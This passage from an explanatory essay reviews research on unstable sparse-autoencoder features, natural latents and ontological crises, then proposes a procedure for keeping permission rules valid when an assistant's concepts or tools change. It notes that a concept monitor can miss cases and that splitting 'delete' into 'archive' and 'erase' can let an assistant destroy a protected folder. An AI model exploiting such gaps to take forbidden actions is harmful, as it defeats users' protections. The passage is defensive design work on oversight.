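Here b is a constant and each dᵢ is a fixed direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as x. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

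‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using many scores at once, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k highest scores. Each direction and its score make up a candidate feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts where its score is high. For example, they might give the name "adverbs of frequency" to a feature that has a high score on "often" and "sometimes".

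If a network used a definite list of concepts and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same network should produce the same features.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

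Features come in no particular order, so an algorithm paired each feature in the first autoencoder with one in the second to maximise the average similarity. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 features.

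Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another run responded to fragments of longer words. A rule that referred to the first feature would have had no matching feature in the second run.

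Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the choice between two random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common, but those studies used fewer features and the penalty instead of TopK. They also found more overlap with the penalty in their own tests.

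In a larger replication, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. That is well above the earlier study's 42%, but the two studies used different networks, numbers of features and matching rules.

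If a rule uses five features picked at random, and each has an independent 75% chance of reappearing in a new run, the probability that all five reappear is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Choosing only stable features would raise that probability to at least 77%.

The type of autoencoder also matters, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on the same layer:

| Type | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
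|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

With more training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

The networks in all these experiments did not change, and the variation came from the autoencoders. The results therefore show that autoencoders do not return a unique list, but not that a network's own categories are unstable.

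### The structure behind the unstable features

Unstable features matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatically generated explanations of unstable features and 11% of those for stable features.

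The unstable features from different runs also lie in much the same region of the space of activations. Each run may be describing that region with a different set of directions, just as two maps of a flat field can locate every point using different axes. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of doing so. This shows that features can be unstable for this reason, though the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real network.

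This is a reason for a specifier to ground Personal in a classifier trained on labelled folders, which can use the whole region, rather than in one feature whose direction may be due to chance in the training run.

A further test compared autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with autoencoders trained on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Few features of the random network were stable, which suggests that stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned. But automatic explanations of the random network's features could still score highly, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a feature corresponds to a real concept.

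### No canonical list of units

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders of different sizes approach a "canonical" set of units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (the units cannot be split further).

To test completeness, the researchers added features from an autoencoder with 1,536 features, one at a time, to one with 768. Adding features that had no close match in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information. For example, only the larger one had a feature for the phrase "make sure".

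The larger autoencoders had a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, each description needs only one. Because training rewards using few features at a time, a large autoencoder may learn "blue square" and have no separate feature for "blue".

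Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features and accounted for 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check the parts, the researchers gave a language model explanations of them and asked it to choose the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

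A rule about personal data would be hard to write if the features were "personal photos", "personal letters" and so on. The specifier would have to list every kind of personal data, and any kind left out would be unprotected. A larger autoencoder might split or combine the features differently, and minimisation can give different results when the vocabulary changes.

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

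### Concepts that different systems share

There is also evidence that separately trained systems develop similar concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites Huh and colleagues (2024) and the success of network-merging methods as signs that modern networks largely converge on common representations. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found stable and consistent categories in the language encoders BERT and ELMo. Some matched existing human labels, such as whether a name refers to a person, but others, such as the difference between large and small numbers, did not.

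This is compatible with the autoencoder results. Two networks can contain the same information even if no method divides it into the same units, just as the two surveyors' maps cover the same field.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one system's concept is guaranteed to be available in another. Suppose Alice and Bob each learn to predict two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent, meaning a quantity that neither observes directly. The theorem assumes two things:

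- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: each latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, exactly when hers also meets a third condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines her latent, and so does X₂ alone.

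Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so hers must also be a function of X₂. Conversely, any information that both parts contain belongs to the connection between them, so any latent that accounts for the connection must include it.

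Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature almost exactly. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

The theorem also works approximately. Suppose Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias, flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common. A second batch of 1,000 flips almost always gives the same answer, so seeing that batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

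Let X₁ and X₂ be two halves of the files in a folder. If every file is in Spanish, the language can be determined from either half, so any latent that fully accounts for the connection between the halves must also determine the language. But "contains personal data" fails the redundancy condition. If a folder of installers contains one hospital letter, the letter is in only one half and can't be inferred from the other. Using the top and bottom of the letter as the two parts might work better, since each may show that the letter is medical. The guarantee could then cover "medical letter" without covering "contains personal data", which is the predicate in the rule.

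Natural latents do not exist for every pair of observations. When one does, the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information Alice needs, but someone still has to work out how to extract it. Two versions of a classifier may also fail the agreement condition, because developers usually retrain a system to change its predictions.

### Concepts a language model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from a list of names fixed in advance, namely the tokens a language model can output. For each token and each layer, the researchers compute a direction in activation space. A small change to the activations in that direction would, on average over 1,000 prompts, make the model more likely to output that token now or later.

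In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced this activity with the same amount along the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also split the activations for a concept into a part along these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but replacing it with the same part from another concept put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. This is good evidence that a language model has some concepts with recognisable names and uses them in what it reports.

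The method covers only part of what a permission rule needs. Typically about 25 of the directions are active at once, they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and each represents a single token. Suppressing the strongest ones reduced performance on two-step reasoning to near zero but hardly affected simple classification. Deciding whether a folder is personal may be more like simple classification.

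A system can also use a distinction without naming it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage that needed an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the most active directions. It appeared there when they asked which part of speech would come next. A monitor that watches for "personal" could therefore miss cases where a system treats a folder as personal.

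A concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, can change even if the list of names stays the same. The same paper reports that further training changed which concepts became active while the system read a user's message. After retraining, the token "personal" would still be on the list, but it might become active for different folders.

### Carrying a goal over to a new description

The same difficulty affects goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered a system that replaces its ontology, meaning the states and objects in its description of the world. A goal defined over the old states may have no definite meaning in the new description, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, a system's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the system adopts a quantum description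 in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs another way to evaluate that goal.

De Blanc solves this by translating new states into old ones. U gives the value of each old state, and φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The value of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation ψ in the other direction, and tries to make each description simulate the other. A program translates a new state into old ones, uses the old description to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back. The translated result should be close to what the new description predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and both descriptions should predict the same observations. The program searches for the φ and ψ that minimise the total mismatch, using only the structure of the two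 descriptions and not the labels on the states.

In de Blanc's example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten searches was:

| New place | Old place | Value if the goal is old place 4 | Value if the goal is old place 2 |
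|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The third column shows de Blanc's result, which matches the obvious answer of standing at the new right-hand end. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal and gives new place 3 half the value. That may be acceptable for a system that maximises a score, but a goal predicate has to be true or false of place 3, and the structure of the corridor gives no reason to choose one over the other.

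De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It applies only to descriptions with a finite number of states, is too slow for large ones, and does not always find the best translation. It also assumes that the system's sensors and actions stay the same, so it does not cover an assistant whose "delete" tool becomes two tools.

Designers could instead define the goal over the system's observations, which can stay the same when its description of the world changes. De Blanc rejected this because an observation or a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world. A restraining bolt does not depend on the agent's concepts because its rules use the bolt's own sensors, but its designers face the same question if they replace those sensors.

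### When one predicate becomes two

A system can also extend its own vocabulary. In predicate invention, a learning program proposes new predicates and keeps those that improve its predictions or plans. Suppose a robot's only predicates describe which objects are on top of which. Picking up a cup sometimes works and sometimes fails, although the robot's description of the situation is the same each time. The program tries predicates computed from the camera image until one separates the successes from the failures. This predicate might be true of cups whose handles face the robot, but it enters the vocabulary with an arbitrary label such as p17, so somebody has to work out what it covers.

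Suppose the file assistant learns in this way that some deletions can be undone and others cannot. Its developer replaces "delete" with two actions. "Archive" moves a folder into compressed storage, and "erase" destroys it. The user's old permission is still among the rules:

Permitted(delete, d1)

This sentence does not mention archiving or erasing, so in ordinary logic it does not determine whether either is permitted. If the specifier minimises Permitted, and the rules state that the three names refer to different actions, the assistant may neither archive nor erase d1. The user will probably notice and complain.

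An old prohibition can fail more dangerously. Suppose the specifier has an open policy, and the rules include Forbidden(delete, d3). Minimising Forbidden now lets the assistant delete d3, although the user had explicitly protected that folder.

To repair the permission, someone has to write a rule linking the old action to the new ones. The table shows what each candidate rule implies when Permitted is minimised.

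| Permission to delete a folder includes permission to | May the assistant archive d1? | May it erase d1? |
|---|---|---|
| (no link) | no | no |
| archive it | yes | no |
| archive it and erase it | yes | yes |
| do one or the other | not settled | not settled |

The right link depends on what the user wanted. If the old "delete" moved folders to a recycle bin, archiving is the closer match. But if the user wanted to get rid of old medical notes, archiving would keep them, so it is not always the more cautious choice.

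A link can also grant permission by accident. Suppose the old rule permits every action that deletes d1:

∀a(Deletes(a, d1) → Permitted(a))

Adding the apparently harmless statement that erasing a folder is one way of deleting it can immediately allow the assistant to erase d1. If deleting is prohibited, the same statement usefully extends the ban to erasing. When an action is split, it is therefore sensible to apply prohibitions to every part automatically, but to require fresh approval for each part before the assistant may take it. If two old actions merge into one, the assistant may take the combined action only if the user had permitted both.

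A program that invents predicates may also miss distinctions that matter to people. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated a drone ship that learns a sailor has fallen overboard while it is under urgent orders to return to port. They tested policies that weighed the rescue against the risk of running out of fuel across 1,000 cases. Some policies made the ship turn back after it had spotted the sailor, which violates a norm that rescuers have a duty to someone they have found.

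Another policy never abandoned a sailor once the ship had spotted them, and it did almost as well on rescues and safe returns. A program that added only predicates with a large effect on those totals might therefore leave out "spotted". Jones and colleagues judged for themselves what people would expect and did not survey anyone.

### A procedure for revision

The following procedure is a proposal and has not been tested. It applies whenever a developer changes the trained system, its tools or the vocabulary of the rules.

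Before the change, the specifier saves the user's original instructions, the rules, the old classifiers with their cut-offs, and the list of which predicates are minimised, fixed or varied. The specifier also needs reference cases, which are real folders and requests that people have labelled. These cases identify a concept by what it should cover, so they remain useful even if the network's internal features change.

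Several signs suggest that a concept has shifted:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The system produces a symbol that no rule mentions | Someone has added, split or renamed a predicate |
| A rule contains a symbol that nothing produces any more | A predicate has disappeared |
| A reference case gets a different answer | A concept's extension has changed |
| The old and new classifiers disagree about current cases | The same, perhaps in cases the reference set does not cover |
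| The monitor refuses or asks about many more actions | Any of these, or a change in what users request |

A program can check for the first two signs by comparing lists of symbols, which would show that "delete" had become "archive" and "erase". The chance of detecting the third sign depends on the number of reference cases. If the new classifier gives a different answer in 1% of cases, 300 randomly chosen reference cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one where the answer changed. The specifier should add borderline cases and some that the assistant found while looking for folders to delete, because a random sample may contain few of either.

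Jones and colleagues point out that an agent has to recognise a new kind of conflict before it acts on its existing policy. The checks should therefore run before the new version can change anything on the disk. Until the specifier resolves any differences, the assistant should take an action only if both the old and new versions permit it. It should take no action that the old version cannot describe, such as erasing a folder.

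This restriction means that more genuine requests go unrecognised. If each version recognises 95% of genuine requests and their errors are independent, only about 90% will be recognised by both. The protection is also limited, because two classifiers trained on similar folders will often make the same mistakes.

During the check, the specifier keeps the rules and the user's instructions fixed but recomputes the conclusions drawn from them. A stored list of permitted actions may depend on the old meaning of a predicate, so the specifier should compute the minimal models from scratch, along with error rates, cut-offs and any precomputed shield. It then compares the new list of permissions with the old one. If the user has granted nothing new, every added permission needs an explanation, such as a corrected classification or a link that someone approved. The specifier should also look for prohibitions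 that have disappeared.

Some changes do not require the user's attention. If a developer renames Personal to Private, and the two versions agree on all the reference cases and on a sample of current ones, the specifier can approve the link. The user should make the decision if a split leaves an old permission unclear, if the versions disagree about a folder that the assistant could destroy, or if a new predicate reveals a difference that the original instruction did not address. The assistant's question to the user should describe the consequences without naming predicates. For d1, the assistant could ask, "Do you want to be able to get this folder back?"
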